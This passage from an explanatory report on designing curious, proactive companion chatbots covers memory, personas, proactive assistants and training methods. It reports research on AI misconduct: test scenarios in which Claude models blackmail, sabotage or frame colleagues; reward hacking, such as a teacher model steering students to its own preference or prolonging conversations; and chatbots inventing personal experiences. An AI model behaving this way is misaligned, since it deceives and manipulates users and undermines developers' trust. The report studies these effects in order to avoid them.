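The chatbot needs a memory to ask about the talk. In a common design, a model writes short notes after each conversation, such as "giving a talk to the beekeeping society on Thursday". Another program converts each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a new message arrives, the program compares the message's embedding with those of the notes and puts the closest-matching notes into the context window.

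Liu and colleagues use a version of this method that also takes account of a note's importance and age:

> salience = similarity × importance × 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of steps since the program last used the note

The program retrieves a note if its salience is above 0.3. Suppose the note about the talk has a similarity of 0.6 to the latest message and an importance of 1. If the note has gone unused for 13 steps, its salience is 0.31, so the program retrieves it. At 14 steps, its salience is 0.29, and the program leaves it out.

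This suits a ten-minute chat, in which an old remark usually matters less as the subject changes. The beekeeper's talk follows a different pattern. The note is most useful on Friday, four days after she mentioned the talk, and of little use a month later. The program also can't rely on similarity to her latest message if she hasn't written one. For a follow-up like this, a builder can store more than the fact itself:

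| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| What happened | She is giving a talk about the hive she lost |
| When to raise it | Friday morning |
| What is still unknown | Whether anyone asked about the mites |
| When to drop it | She has mentioned the result, ignored the question or asked not to discuss it |

The last part prevents the chatbot from bringing up something that is already over. OpenAI acknowledges that Pulse may offer tips for a project the user has finished.

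Retrieving memories by similarity can also bring up something the user would rather not discuss. If the beekeeper had once written about her father's death, a question about repairing his old hives could retrieve that note. The note would help the chatbot answer tactfully, but that doesn't mean the chatbot should mention his death. None of the eight criteria in Inner Thoughts covers whether the other person would welcome the subject, so a builder of a companion app would have to add one.

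### A follow-up and a recital

Using a memory well often means mentioning very little of it. On Friday, the chatbot might write, "Good morning! I remember that you keep bees, lost a hive last winter and had a talk this week. How are you feeling today?" Here the chatbot is reciting correct facts that the user already knows, and its question would suit anyone on any morning.

A timely follow-up would be, "Did anyone ask about the mites?" The chatbot would be building on their earlier conversation without repeating it, and asking for the one thing missing from the record. She would understand why the question comes now, though it would make no sense to anyone else. Reciting the earlier conversation back to her is the kind of repetition that Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 discourages.

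Recall can also feel intrusive because of where the information came from. The beekeeper told the chatbot about her talk herself, but many newer assistants also read email and calendars. *Google tests proactive AI guidance app* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes Dreambeans, an experimental app that writes daily "stories" based on a user's Google accounts. In a Google manager's example, the app used an email confirming a delivery of puppy treats to suggest ways to use them in training. The suggestion was relevant, but Hutchinson found the idea of such an app "a little intrusive" and perhaps creepy.

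Siegler (2026), an investor and blogger, also warns in *Profoundly Proactive* that suggestions can seem creepy when they reveal how much a service knows, but thinks two of the new assistants handle this well. These are two writers' impressions, not experimental findings. A cautious builder could have the chatbot follow up only on what the user has told it directly, and ask permission before using anything else.

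### A chatbot with no weekend to report

A chatbot that remembers the conversation and asks about it at the right time can still sound like an interviewer if it never offers anything of its own. Self-disclosure is difficult, though, because a chatbot has no personal life to talk about.

Inner Thoughts gets around this by making up experiences. When someone in a chat mentions trying yoga, the chatbot replies that it loves yoga too and works as an instructor. Another AI participant says it wrote a song last weekend. The morning run was also fictional. One person who judged the simulated chats liked that participants brought in "their own experiences", so these inventions may have contributed to the 82% preference.

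Oh and colleagues tested the effect of such inventions more directly. They had people discuss real worries about their careers with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. First, the chatbot asked each person about their concern until it had enough detail. The researchers then compared three versions:

- The first had no persona, meaning no invented character.
- The second also had no persona, but could make brief, general disclosures. It told one person who was considering medical school that it admired cardiology.
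- The third had an invented persona who had faced a similar problem. The system wrote five, each with a background and a story of how they had dealt with the problem, and the user chose one.

The researchers recruited 210 people and analysed the answers of 170 after excluding those who failed an attention check or strayed from their concern. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 7.

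| Measure | No persona | General disclosure | Matching persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the user | 4.19 | 4.24 | 5.75 |
| Feeling of a bond | 2.89 | 3.25 | 4.26 |
| Engagement | 4.57 | 4.92 | 5.56 |
| Naturalness | 4.76 | 4.66 | 5.05 |

The matching persona clearly increased rapport, although the bond score was only slightly above the middle of the scale. General disclosures did much less, so it isn't enough for a chatbot to say "I've felt that too". The persona made the conversation seem only slightly more natural, and that difference wasn't statistically significant.

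Only users in the persona group chose their conversation partner, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that this could have raised the scores.

The researchers also had GPT-4o rate how personal each message was. With the matching persona, users shared something deeply personal after 62% of the chatbot's deep disclosures, compared with after 25% of its other messages. With general disclosures, the figures were 43% and 45%. This suggests users reciprocated when the story matched their own concern.

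But they didn't disclose more overall. On a scale from 0 to 3, their messages averaged 0.78 with the persona, 0.90 without one and 1.11 with general disclosures. The persona group had disclosed slightly less even before the persona appeared, which may account for some of the gap. Users may also have spent part of the chat asking about the persona's story. In one reply, the persona says "Yes" and explains how it became more visible to senior managers and won a promotion.

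### The trouble with invented experience

That reply builds rapport, but it also offers an invented person's experience as evidence that becoming more visible leads to promotion. The advice may be good, but the story makes it seem better supported than it is.

In the experiment, people chose the persona from a list of profiles and rated it as a "virtual agent", so they had good reason to know it was a character. A user of a companion app might not have those clues. Oh and colleagues warn that a persona that pretends to share a human experience could create undue trust or discourage someone from seeking professional help in conversations about mental health, trauma or medical advice. They consider career advice less risky.

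Invented experiences are also hard to keep consistent. A chatbot that claims to have gone running may have to answer questions about the route, then remember its answers next month. If the user realises that the run never happened, they may also doubt the chatbot's interest in their life.

Designers could instead keep the persona but present it openly as fiction, as a game or novel does. The user can then enjoy the character's stories without mistaking them for evidence.

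Another option is to use real people's experiences. The persona's clearest advantage was that users found it relevant to them, and a true account of someone with the same problem could be relevant too. The chatbot might tell the beekeeper how an experienced keeper explained a similar loss to an audience, and say where the account came from. Oh and colleagues didn't test this, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit would remain without a character who claims to have had the same problem.

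The chatbot can also give the user something to respond to without inventing a life for itself. It can talk about things it has actually done or offer opinions it can support with reasons. If it has compared two guides to treating mites, it can say where they disagree and which one seems better suited to a small garden. If the user asks about its weekend, it can say that it doesn't have weekends and return to something from their last conversation.

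### Assistants that message first

Assistants launched in 2025 and 2026 usually avoid having nothing to say because they can search for information or look through the user's accounts. OpenAI released Pulse to subscribers on its most expensive personal plan in September 2025. Its cards could include next steps towards a goal, a draft meeting agenda or a reminder to buy a birthday present. One student had been planning time off during a grant period in Taiwan, and Pulse suggested timing the trips to the release of train tickets. The student called the card "incredibly helpful" and several steps ahead of the conversation.

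Pulse sometimes asks questions too. In one of OpenAI's examples, it asks what sort of hotel the user prefers and says the answer will help decide what goes in the next day's cards. This is a set question with an obvious purpose, unlike the questions about earphones disguised as small talk about fishing.

A year later, companies began to sell assistants that work continuously. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), users can message it in its own app or on WhatsApp. Once a user gives it a goal, Muse helps them make a plan and then works on it by itself.

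OpenAI's dots followed on 29 September. *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents", and *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each has its own cloud computer and browser. Dots can monitor a user's work and suggest or complete the next step, but they ask for approval before taking sensitive actions.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example of the initiative the company has in mind. An assistant notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks whether the shop will refund the difference, then starts the request once the user approves. The assistant has an obvious reason to message the user, and the matter ends when the refund arrives.

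This is useful initiative, but it does little to build a relationship, since people welcome a refund with or without rapport. A companion app has fewer such tasks to do, so a builder who wants it to message first may fall back on something like "Thinking of you!", which works much like a question asked to keep the user engaged.

### How users have reacted

Most of what is publicly known about users' reactions comes from companies and reviewers, who have seen these products over weeks at most. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) describes the launch of Dots as "generally positively received". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that the company had limited the first release partly to learn how people would use it. By December, OpenAI had extended Dots to a cheaper plan. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today*, a reviewer considered unrequested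 help the best thing about having such an assistant, after the assistant spotted something the reviewer had missed.

Siegler reports being impressed almost daily by messages from these assistants, such as a reminder to answer an email before its deadline. Siegler thinks these messages help people who don't know what to ask for, and keep them using a service after they have tried their first idea. Continued use also benefits the company, so it doesn't prove that people welcome the messages. Muse's popularity doesn't prove it either. The app was still at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks after its launch, but people may have downloaded it for the tasks they could give it.

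The main reservations are about privacy and frequency. Muse's features worried some privacy experts, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). When Pulse came out, Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* asked how often people would want an AI to contact them unprompted.

OpenAI's early tests suggest that the answer depends partly on how much control people have. Many students who tried Pulse found it useful only after they told it what they wanted to see, so OpenAI added more ways to give feedback. The chatbot could give the beekeeper control simply by asking on Monday whether she would like it to check in after the talk.

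## Training the behaviour into the model

A timer can run the model on Friday morning, and a stored note can mention the beekeeper's talk. The model may still write "How are you feeling today?" instead of "Did anyone ask about the mites?" Instructions mostly change how often a model asks questions. Training can also improve its judgement, as fine-tuning did with abrupt messages and with when to stay silent in a group chat.

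To train curiosity or initiative, a developer needs a standard for which messages are good. That standard can come from example conversations, how a conversation turns out, how much the model finds out about the user, or a written description of a character. In each case, the model learns to meet the standard, which may differ from what the developer intended.

### Imitating example conversations

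The simplest method is to fine-tune the model to imitate conversations in which a chatbot behaves as intended. Suitable conversations are scarce, so researchers usually have language models write them. *Enhancing User-Oriented Proactivity in Open-Domain Dialogues with Critic Guidance* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the User-oriented Proactive Chatbot, which learned from conversations it had revised under a second model's supervision.

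The researchers had GPT-4 write 800 short user backgrounds from 40 groups of occupations. The backgrounds included careers, hobbies and personalities, and some of the personalities were unpleasant. A large open model, Qwen1.5-72B, played the users. The chatbot, a smaller model from the same family, was given no information about them in advance. It greeted each user, the user introduced themselves, and the two chatted freely until they had completed five exchanges.

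A critic, GPT-3.5 with the user's background in its prompt, scored each reply after the greeting. It gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for relevance to the user's background, value, and how much the reply would interest the user. If any score fell below 4, the chatbot rewrote the reply using the critic's reasons. In the first round, the chatbot rewrote 37.7% of its replies.

The researchers then discarded any conversation with a reply that still scored too low or had improved on too few of the three measures. They fine-tuned the chatbot on the rest and repeated the process with the improved chatbot, for four rounds in all. The table gives the critic's average scores for versions of the chatbot that went through different amounts of this training.

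| Training data | Relevance | Interest | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.52 | 3.63 | 3.62 |
| Unrevised conversations | 4.42 | 3.55 | 3.53 |
| Revised conversations | 4.53 | 3.67 | 3.64 |
| Revised conversations, collected afresh each round | 4.58 | 3.74 | 3.76 |
| The same, without the difficult conversations | 4.86 | 3.94 | 3.93 |

Training the chatbot to imitate unrevised conversations made it slightly worse. Revising the conversations did little more than reverse this decline, and the largest improvement came from leaving out the difficult conversations.

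The scores overstate the method's benefit because the critic that judged the chatbot, GPT-3.5, had also selected its training data. GPT-3.5 scored the finished chatbot about 0.3 higher than the original model on each measure, while GPT-4 scored it only 0.08 to 0.16 higher. The benefit also depends on the starting model, as the method barely changed the scores of Vicuna-33B, another model of similar size.

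A test with people was more favourable. Sixty-two participants chatted about anything they liked with the trained chatbot and with Llama 3 70B, without knowing which was which, and about 79% preferred the trained one overall. They were judging their own conversations, which is the right test for rapport. But Llama is a different model, so the result can't show how much of the preference was due to the training.

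### What else the examples teach

A model that imitates conversations learns whatever they have in common. In these conversations, every user starts by introducing themselves, which gives the chatbot an obvious subject. In one sample, the trained chatbot asked a user about supply-chain management, and when the user mentioned blockchain technology, it asked how they were putting it into practice. That is a good follow-up, but some users, like the hiker who asked for a packing list, don't start by describing their careers, so the chatbot lacks that obvious subject.

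The critic also scored every reply on how relevant it was to the user's background and how interesting it was to them. A chatbot that only told someone how long dough takes to rise would probably have scored poorly for relevance and had to try again. The conversations therefore contain few examples of leaving a subject alone. They are also all five exchanges long, so the model has little chance to learn how to respond when someone wants to leave.

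Discarding the difficult conversations also has a drawback. The researchers gave those users another chance in the next round, but anyone who remained difficult throughout never entered the training data. These users may well include people who give short answers, the kind of user the older prompt had failed with on the travel robot.

The revisions may also have relied on facts the user had not mentioned, because the critic knew the user's background and could have hinted at it in its reasons. The model would then be imitating replies that nobody could have written from the conversation alone.

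Imitation also backfired in a 2025 experiment by Huang and colleagues on gathering information for professional writing tasks. They had a language model write conversations in which an assistant finds out the missing details of a task. Fine-tuning on these conversations lowered GPT-4o's score for the finished task from 0.51 to 0.47 and a small Qwen model's from 0.50 to 0.46. The model that wrote the examples was given the missing details, so its questions led straight to them. A model trained on those questions can copy their form, but it doesn't have the missing details of the next task to guide it.

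### Rewarding whole conversations

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody has to write perfect examples, but everything depends on the score. Ratings of single replies undervalue questions, so Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by the conversation it leads to. Their method has five steps:

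1. The model writes several possible replies to the user's latest message.
2. For each reply, a simulated user with a goal of its own continues the conversation with the model for a few turns. The researchers repeat this, because the same reply can lead to different conversations.
3. A program scores each of the resulting conversations.
4. The average of these scores becomes the reply's reward.
5. Training makes replies with a higher reward more likely.

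The score has three parts:

> score = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

Task success compares the result with what the user wanted, for example by checking whether the finished program works. The second part is a penalty, capped at 1, for the amount of text the user has to read and write. The setting λ controls how heavily length counts. An LLM judge rates interactivity, or how engaging the conversation is, from 0 to 1.

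Suppose the chatbot gives the woman with the flat loaf a general answer about rising times. In the simulated continuations, success averages 0.4, the length penalty 0.5 and interactivity 0.3, so the reply scores 0.2. If the chatbot instead asks whether her new kitchen is colder, the averages are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, so the question scores 1.1. Training on these scores makes the model more likely to ask, because asking led to better bread in the simulations.

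The score can also reward a question that doesn't help. If the direct answer had led to an equally successful conversation of the same length, it would have scored 0.7, but the question would still have scored 1.1 because the judge rated its conversation as livelier. A developer who wants questions only where they help should keep the interactivity part of the score small or leave it out.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, to help simulated users write documents, write programs and solve mathematics problems. They compared it with the original model and with a version whose prompt encouraged it to ask follow-up and clarifying questions. The table shows the results for one of their four training variants.

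| Task | Measure | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Similarity to the intended text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| | Interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Program | Passed its tests (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| | Interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Mathematics | Correct answers (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| | Interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

Training beat prompting on every measure, and the trained model produced less text. In the document task, the interactivity score doubled, but the documents improved modestly. Since interactivity was part of the reward, some of the increase in that score may reflect the model learning what the judge scores highly.

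One of the programming conversations shows how the reward works. A simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model writes one immediately, but also converts everything to lower case and removes common words without being asked. The user has to correct it, and the final program still fails. The trained model first asks about the details the user has left open, and its program passes. A judge that rates only the helpfulness of the first reply prefers the original model's, but the reward based on simulated continuations of the conversation strongly favours the trained model's question.

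### How people found the trained model

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement over at least eight exchanges with one of the three versions. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% over the original. Of its users, 63.8% found it highly engaging, compared with 42.6% of the original model's users.

People also finished 10.4% faster with the trained model than with the original, and 15.6% faster than with the version prompted to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. One participant complained that the prompted version repeated "the same questions over and over". Another liked the trained model because it made them think of things they had never considered. But one user said the trained model had also asked them to repeat information they had already given.

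Participants also rated the conversation after every three exchanges. Between the sixth and ninth exchanges, ratings of the original model fell, while those of the other two versions rose. The sessions lasted about half an hour, so they are weak evidence about companionship over months, but the results suggest that people don't necessarily tire of questions that advance their own work.

### Better judgement and a higher rate

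One experiment separates two effects of the training. The researchers took the version trained only on programming and asked it questions about short texts, some ambiguous and some clear.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 52.8% | 27.7% |

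The trained model was better at telling clear requests from unclear ones, with a gap of 25 percentage points compared with 7 for the original. A standing instruction struggles to produce that improvement. But the training also nearly tripled the rate of unnecessary questions, which users could notice more than the useful ones in an app where most requests are clear.

The result is also encouraging because a habit learned from programming carried over to a different task. But both tasks involve unclear requests, so neither tests whether the model would ask a beekeeper about her talk.

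### Rewarding questions for what they bring out

Simulating, for every reply, several ways the conversation could continue takes a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues use less by rewarding each question according to whether its answer contains information that is new to the model.

The researchers began with 519 types of writing task, such as a plan for teaching mathematics to seven-year-olds, from 266 professionals in 25 fields. They gave the model the aim and the facts a user would normally provide, but hid the usual procedure and the requirements for the finished document. A simulated user could see everything, and the model could ask it up to five questions. GPT-4o then wrote the document, and a judge checked it against the hidden requirements.

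To score a question, the program divides the hidden information into sentences, and the simulated user lists the ones it would need to answer. The question earns 1 if the user lists at least one sentence and 0 otherwise. The researchers rewarded each question individually instead of waiting for the finished document, because it is hard to tell from a long document which of five questions helped.

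The trained model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, raised the score for the finished task from 0.50 to 0.65. GPT-4o reached 0.51 when it asked the questions itself, and 0.57 after training on the questions people ask in real meetings. The small model improved more in the humanities, from 0.45 to 0.71, than in technology, where it rose from 0.48 to 0.53.

Three human annotators also compared 30 pairs of questions from the trained model and OpenAI's o3-mini. They preferred the trained model's question 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20% of the time, and the rest were ties. Their instructions were to favour questions that inspire new ideas, which helps a model trained to look beyond the obvious.

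One sample question is less impressive. For the mathematics plan, the trained model asks the teacher, "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework", followed by a list of conditions. The question matches the hidden requirements well, so it probably earns the reward. But a teacher who came for help with a lesson plan might reasonably expect the assistant to answer that question itself. The reward doesn't measure how hard a question is to answer, or whether the user would want to answer it.

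The reward's definition also doesn't exclude repeats, so a question that draws out the same sentence a second time earns another point. A companion app trained this way on personal facts could earn as much reward by asking about the user's sister again as by asking something new.

### Rewarding the model for learning about the user

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, avoid this problem by rewarding the model only when it learns something new about the user. They take the idea from reinforcement learning, where "curiosity" is a bonus a program receives for reducing its uncertainty about its surroundings.

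In the main experiment, a chatbot teaches a simulated student who prefers either stories or hands-on activities, but the chatbot isn't told which. After each exchange, a separate model reads the conversation and estimates the probability that the student is each type. These probabilities are the belief over user types. The experimenters assigned the student's type, so they can check how much probability the belief gives to the true one.

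Suppose the student prefers stories. Before the lesson, the belief gives each type a probability of 0.5. The chatbot asks how the student likes to learn, the student says through stories, and the probability of the true type rises to 0.9, where it stays for two more exchanges. At each exchange, a developer could reward the model for how far this probability exceeds 0.5, the level of a pure guess, or for how much it has risen since the previous exchange.

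| | Before the lesson | Exchange 1 | Exchange 2 | Exchange 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the true type | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| Reward for accuracy above chance | | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Reward for the gain in accuracy | | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

If the lesson went on for ten more exchanges, the model would earn another 4.0 from the accuracy reward and nothing from the gain. The accuracy reward therefore encourages the model to keep the student talking after it has learned what it needs to know.

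### Why curiosity stays a means

The reward for gains is an example of potential-based reward shaping, a method with a mathematical guarantee. The developer assigns a number, the potential φ, to every possible belief. Here it is the probability of the true type minus that of a guess. The model's reward at each step becomes:

> ordinary reward + γ × φ(new belief) − φ(old belief)

The ordinary reward is whatever the developer was already using, such as a score for the quality of the lesson. The discount γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If b₀ is the belief at the start and b₁ and b₂ are the next two, the bonuses from the first two steps add up to:

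> γφ(b₁) − φ(b₀) + γ[γφ(b₂) − φ(b₁)] = γ²φ(b₂) − φ(b₀)

The two terms with b₁ cancel, and so do the terms with every later belief except the last. After n steps, the total is γⁿφ(bₙ) − φ(b₀). In a conversation without a fixed end, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, which leaves only −φ(b₀). This depends only on the belief before the chatbot has written anything, so it adds the same amount to every strategy's total reward and can't change which strategy is best.

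The bonus can still make the best strategy easier to find, because it rewards a useful question immediately, even in the first exchange. Without it, the model gets only a single score at the end of a lesson, which makes it hard to tell which messages helped. Over the whole conversation, however, a question is worth asking only if the answer improves the lesson.

Real lessons end, so the guarantee holds exactly only if the developer deducts the remaining potential at the end. Wan and colleagues describe no such deduction. In their experiments, the bonus is the difference between successive beliefs, multiplied by nine to balance it against the ordinary reward. A model that discovers the student's type therefore keeps the 0.4 as a reward for the discovery itself. But it can earn this only once, so the bonus gives it no reason to keep asking.

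### What the curiosity reward produced

The experiment confirmed the problem with rewarding accuracy at every exchange. As training went on, models rewarded this way had longer conversations, and fewer of those conversations finished within the limit. This did not happen with models trained on gains.

Wan and colleagues tried several versions of the bonus. One rewards the gain in the logarithm of the probability, so that correcting a confident mistake earns more. A rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.5 earns 1.61 and a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.59, while the plain version gives 0.4 for both. Another rewards low entropy, meaning certainty, whether or not the belief is right. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the lessons with those of a model trained without a bonus. The table shows how often it preferred the model with the bonus.

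| Bonus | Better adapted to the student | Better lesson overall |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at each exchange | 63% | 40.5% |
| Gain in accuracy | 75% | 40% |
| Gain in the logarithm | 74% | 57.5% |
| Certainty (low entropy) | 48% | 65% |

The gain in accuracy produced the best adaptation but worse lessons. The logarithmic version produced adaptation that was almost as good and improved the lessons, though the researchers don't explain why.

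Adaptation improved mostly with students who liked stories. With them, the model trained on gains in accuracy won 94% of comparisons, compared with 56.5% for students who liked hands-on activities. This suggests that the model without a bonus had learned a style that already suited the hands-on students, and that the bonus mainly helped the students it didn't suit.

The entropy bonus had a more worrying effect. Its 48% average comes from 96% for students who liked hands-on activities and 0.5% for those who liked stories. A model can make the belief certain by finding out what the student prefers or by pushing every student towards the same preference. In a sample lesson, the student says they love stories and games. The teacher answers, "I actually prefer hands-on learning too", and suggests experiments. The student then says they learn best by doing things, and they make a playdough model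 of the circulatory system together.

This version also scored highest for overall quality, because the judge's instructions for that comparison did not mention the student's preferences. A developer who looked only at quality would have chosen the teacher that overrode half its students. A companion app rewarded for predicting its users could go wrong in the same way, by making them more predictable.

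Even the better versions found a rather mechanical solution. Two sample lessons from the model trained on the logarithm, one about blood circulation and one about breathing, open almost identically. The teacher offers a hands-on activity, and the student says they usually learn better through stories or games. The teacher then shows curiosity with a stock question about how the student usually likes to learn, which the student has just explained. The teacher does adapt afterwards, with a story about a superhero.

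The model needs only a stock question to tell two types of student apart. Real users don't fit a short list of types, and the developer has to know a user's true type to calculate the accuracy reward. The researchers designed a harder task, in which a fitness adviser must pick one of eight recommendations based on five facts about the user. They tested it with a scripted agent instead of a trained model. The agent asked fixed questions such as "Are you introverted or extroverted?" and succeeded 88% of the time. All these users were simulated and very easy to please. In a lesson from the model rewarded for accuracy at each exchange, the teacher invents story after story about animals like bookworms who travel through time, and the student says they are learning a lot.

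### Training a character

A developer can describe the character the chatbot should have and train the model towards it, instead of rewarding particular messages. Large AI companies do this but publish few details. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) provides a complete version of this method that anyone can use.

Their method begins with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The one for a humorous character includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The researchers wrote constitutions for eleven characters, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a loving one. They suggest the method might one day instil curiosity, but none of the eleven was designed to be curious.

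In the next stage, called distillation, a larger model (the teacher) gets the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of messages in character. The model being trained (the student) answers the same messages without the constitution. For each message, training makes the student more likely to give the teacher's answer and less likely to give its own. The student gradually learns to respond as the teacher does, without needing the constitution in its prompt.

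In the last stage, the student writes more training material about itself. It produces 10,000 answers to prompts such as a request for a long biography describing its beliefs and values. It also produces 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides as the same character. Fine-tuning on this text is meant to fill in details that the ten statements leave out.

Maiya and colleagues applied the method to three small open models and compared the results with prompting. They first asked the models 500 questions, adding an instruction to drop any role-play and answer naturally. The trained models mostly stayed in character, as though it had become their default, while the prompted ones often went back to answering like a generic assistant.

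A second test is relevant to drift in long conversations, where a model continues in the style of its own earlier replies. The original, untrained model wrote the first reply, the user wrote "Tell me more", and a trained model continued. A classifier then judged whether the continuation was in character, with a score of 1 meaning perfect identification. Models trained by distillation alone scored 0.66 to 0.84, and those with the full training scored 0.86 to 0.95. A trained character can therefore return after an ordinary assistant's reply, at least once.

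An LLM judge also rated the trained models' answers more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 56.5% for Gemma. The difference for Gemma is within the margin of error, and the researchers noticed that Gemma exaggerated less when prompted. The judge was also the teacher model, so it may have favoured answers that resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this kind of circularity and recommend human raters.

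Training also changed behaviour that the constitution's statements don't describe. The researchers repeatedly gave each model two traits to choose from, such as pedantic or supportive, and had the judge identify which one its reply expressed. Training on the loving character made the models choose gentle traits more often and opposing ones less often, although the constitution describes only traits the character should have. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits also became more alike, with the average correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.87.

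The models lost little ability overall, but the loving version of Qwen dropped from 54.7 to 47.4 on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The loving versions of the other two models did not show this drop, but a builder training a warm companion should check for it.

The method has a weakness in teaching curiosity, because the student learns to copy what the teacher does under a prompt. If "I am curious about people" makes the teacher ask everyone about their favourite loaf, the student will learn to ask that too, and the builder can no longer remove the habit by editing a line of the prompt. Maiya and colleagues observe that their training changes the manner of a reply more than its content. Initiative depends on content and timing, and none of their tests measured either.

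### How far a trained character carries over

No one can write training examples for every conversation, so a trained character is useful only if it extends to situations the training did not cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic with older Claude models. They used fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime. These tests measured misconduct rather than curiosity, but the results still help show which kinds of training data produce behaviour that carries over to new situations.

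Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant faces a very similar temptation and doesn't give in, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. They then replaced the answers with ones in which the assistant also discusses its values and why it is declining, and the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved equally well in both sets of examples, so the further improvement came from the added discussion of its values and reasons.

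Next they trained the model on a different kind of text, conversations in which a user faces an ethical problem and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. This worked as well as the best training on similar dilemmas while using a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The result depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the misconduct rate was 19%.

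They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these lowered the blackmail rate on the test from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and explained what the character was thinking. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

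The same work contains examples of training that did not carry over to new situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from the training data, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas. Earlier, Anthropic had trained the Claude 4 models' conduct almost entirely in ordinary chat, which did not prepare them to behave well as agents with tools.

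Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Companion apps nearly always give their chatbot a new name and personality, so they may lose part of the character that the model's developer trained into it.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reporting that in Anthropic's experience alignment training often generalises poorly and efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside models, now works partly on predicting the effects of a given kind of training.

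The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over unusually well after discarding several that did not, and they acknowledge that they can't fully explain why the successful ones work. Their test also has a clearer standard than curiosity does, because blackmail is wrong in every scenario, while a question about someone's father may be welcome one day and painful another.

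For a companion app, the most promising lesson is to include the reasons for a chatbot's behaviour in its training data. A chatbot can't very well tell the beekeeper why it has decided not to mention her father, but the narrator of a training story could explain that the character noticed the connection, saw that she was busy with the hives and decided not to bring him up. Nobody has yet tested whether such stories make a chatbot's curiosity more considerate. A builder who tries them should test the chatbot under the name the app will use, both with people who want to talk and with people who only want a quick answer, such as how long dough should rise.

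## What happens to the relationship over weeks of use

A companion app has to please the same person for weeks, but most experiments so far have lasted a single session. If Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal are right that friendliness matters less as two people get to know each other, a chatbot that does well in its first conversation may do worse in later ones.

### When the novelty wears off

Researchers were studying how people interact with conversational programs over weeks well before language models. In the early 2000s, a team at MIT built FitTrack, in which an animated exercise adviser called Laura talked with each user for about ten minutes a day for a month. The team scripted all 30 conversations, and users replied mainly by choosing from menus.

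One version of Laura made small talk, joked, sympathised and referred to earlier conversations. It was an early staged system, because the team introduced these habits in a fixed order over the first seven conversations. The other version gave the same exercise advice with almost none of this. Near the end of the month, users of the sociable version rated their bond with Laura 4.64 out of 7, compared with 4.33 for the plain version. In the final conversation, 69% of them chose a farewell that included saying they would miss her, compared with 35% of users of the plain version.

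The bond didn't make them exercise more. Most of the users the team interviewed also found the conversations repetitive at some point, even though the team had tried to vary them. The repetition annoyed users, and a few became less motivated to exercise. A script can therefore sustain a modest bond for a month, but people eventually notice the repetition.

In a study published in 2021, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University looked at free conversation instead. They had 118 people, mostly students, chat every other day for three weeks with Mitsuku, which had won a prize for the best social chatbot four times. After each of the seven conversations, participants rated aspects such as intimacy, empathy and the quality of the interaction, and their ratings fell from one conversation to the next.

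The results were different for Replika, a companion app. Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 25 of its users over 12 weeks for *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* (2022). Closeness grew gradually, mostly as social penetration theory predicts, though users varied widely in when they began to confide. Replika could take part in a variety of interactions, which Laura's scripts lacked, and this helped users feel closer to it. But interviews can't separate the effect of the app from the kind of person who keeps using it.

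### A month at five levels of warmth

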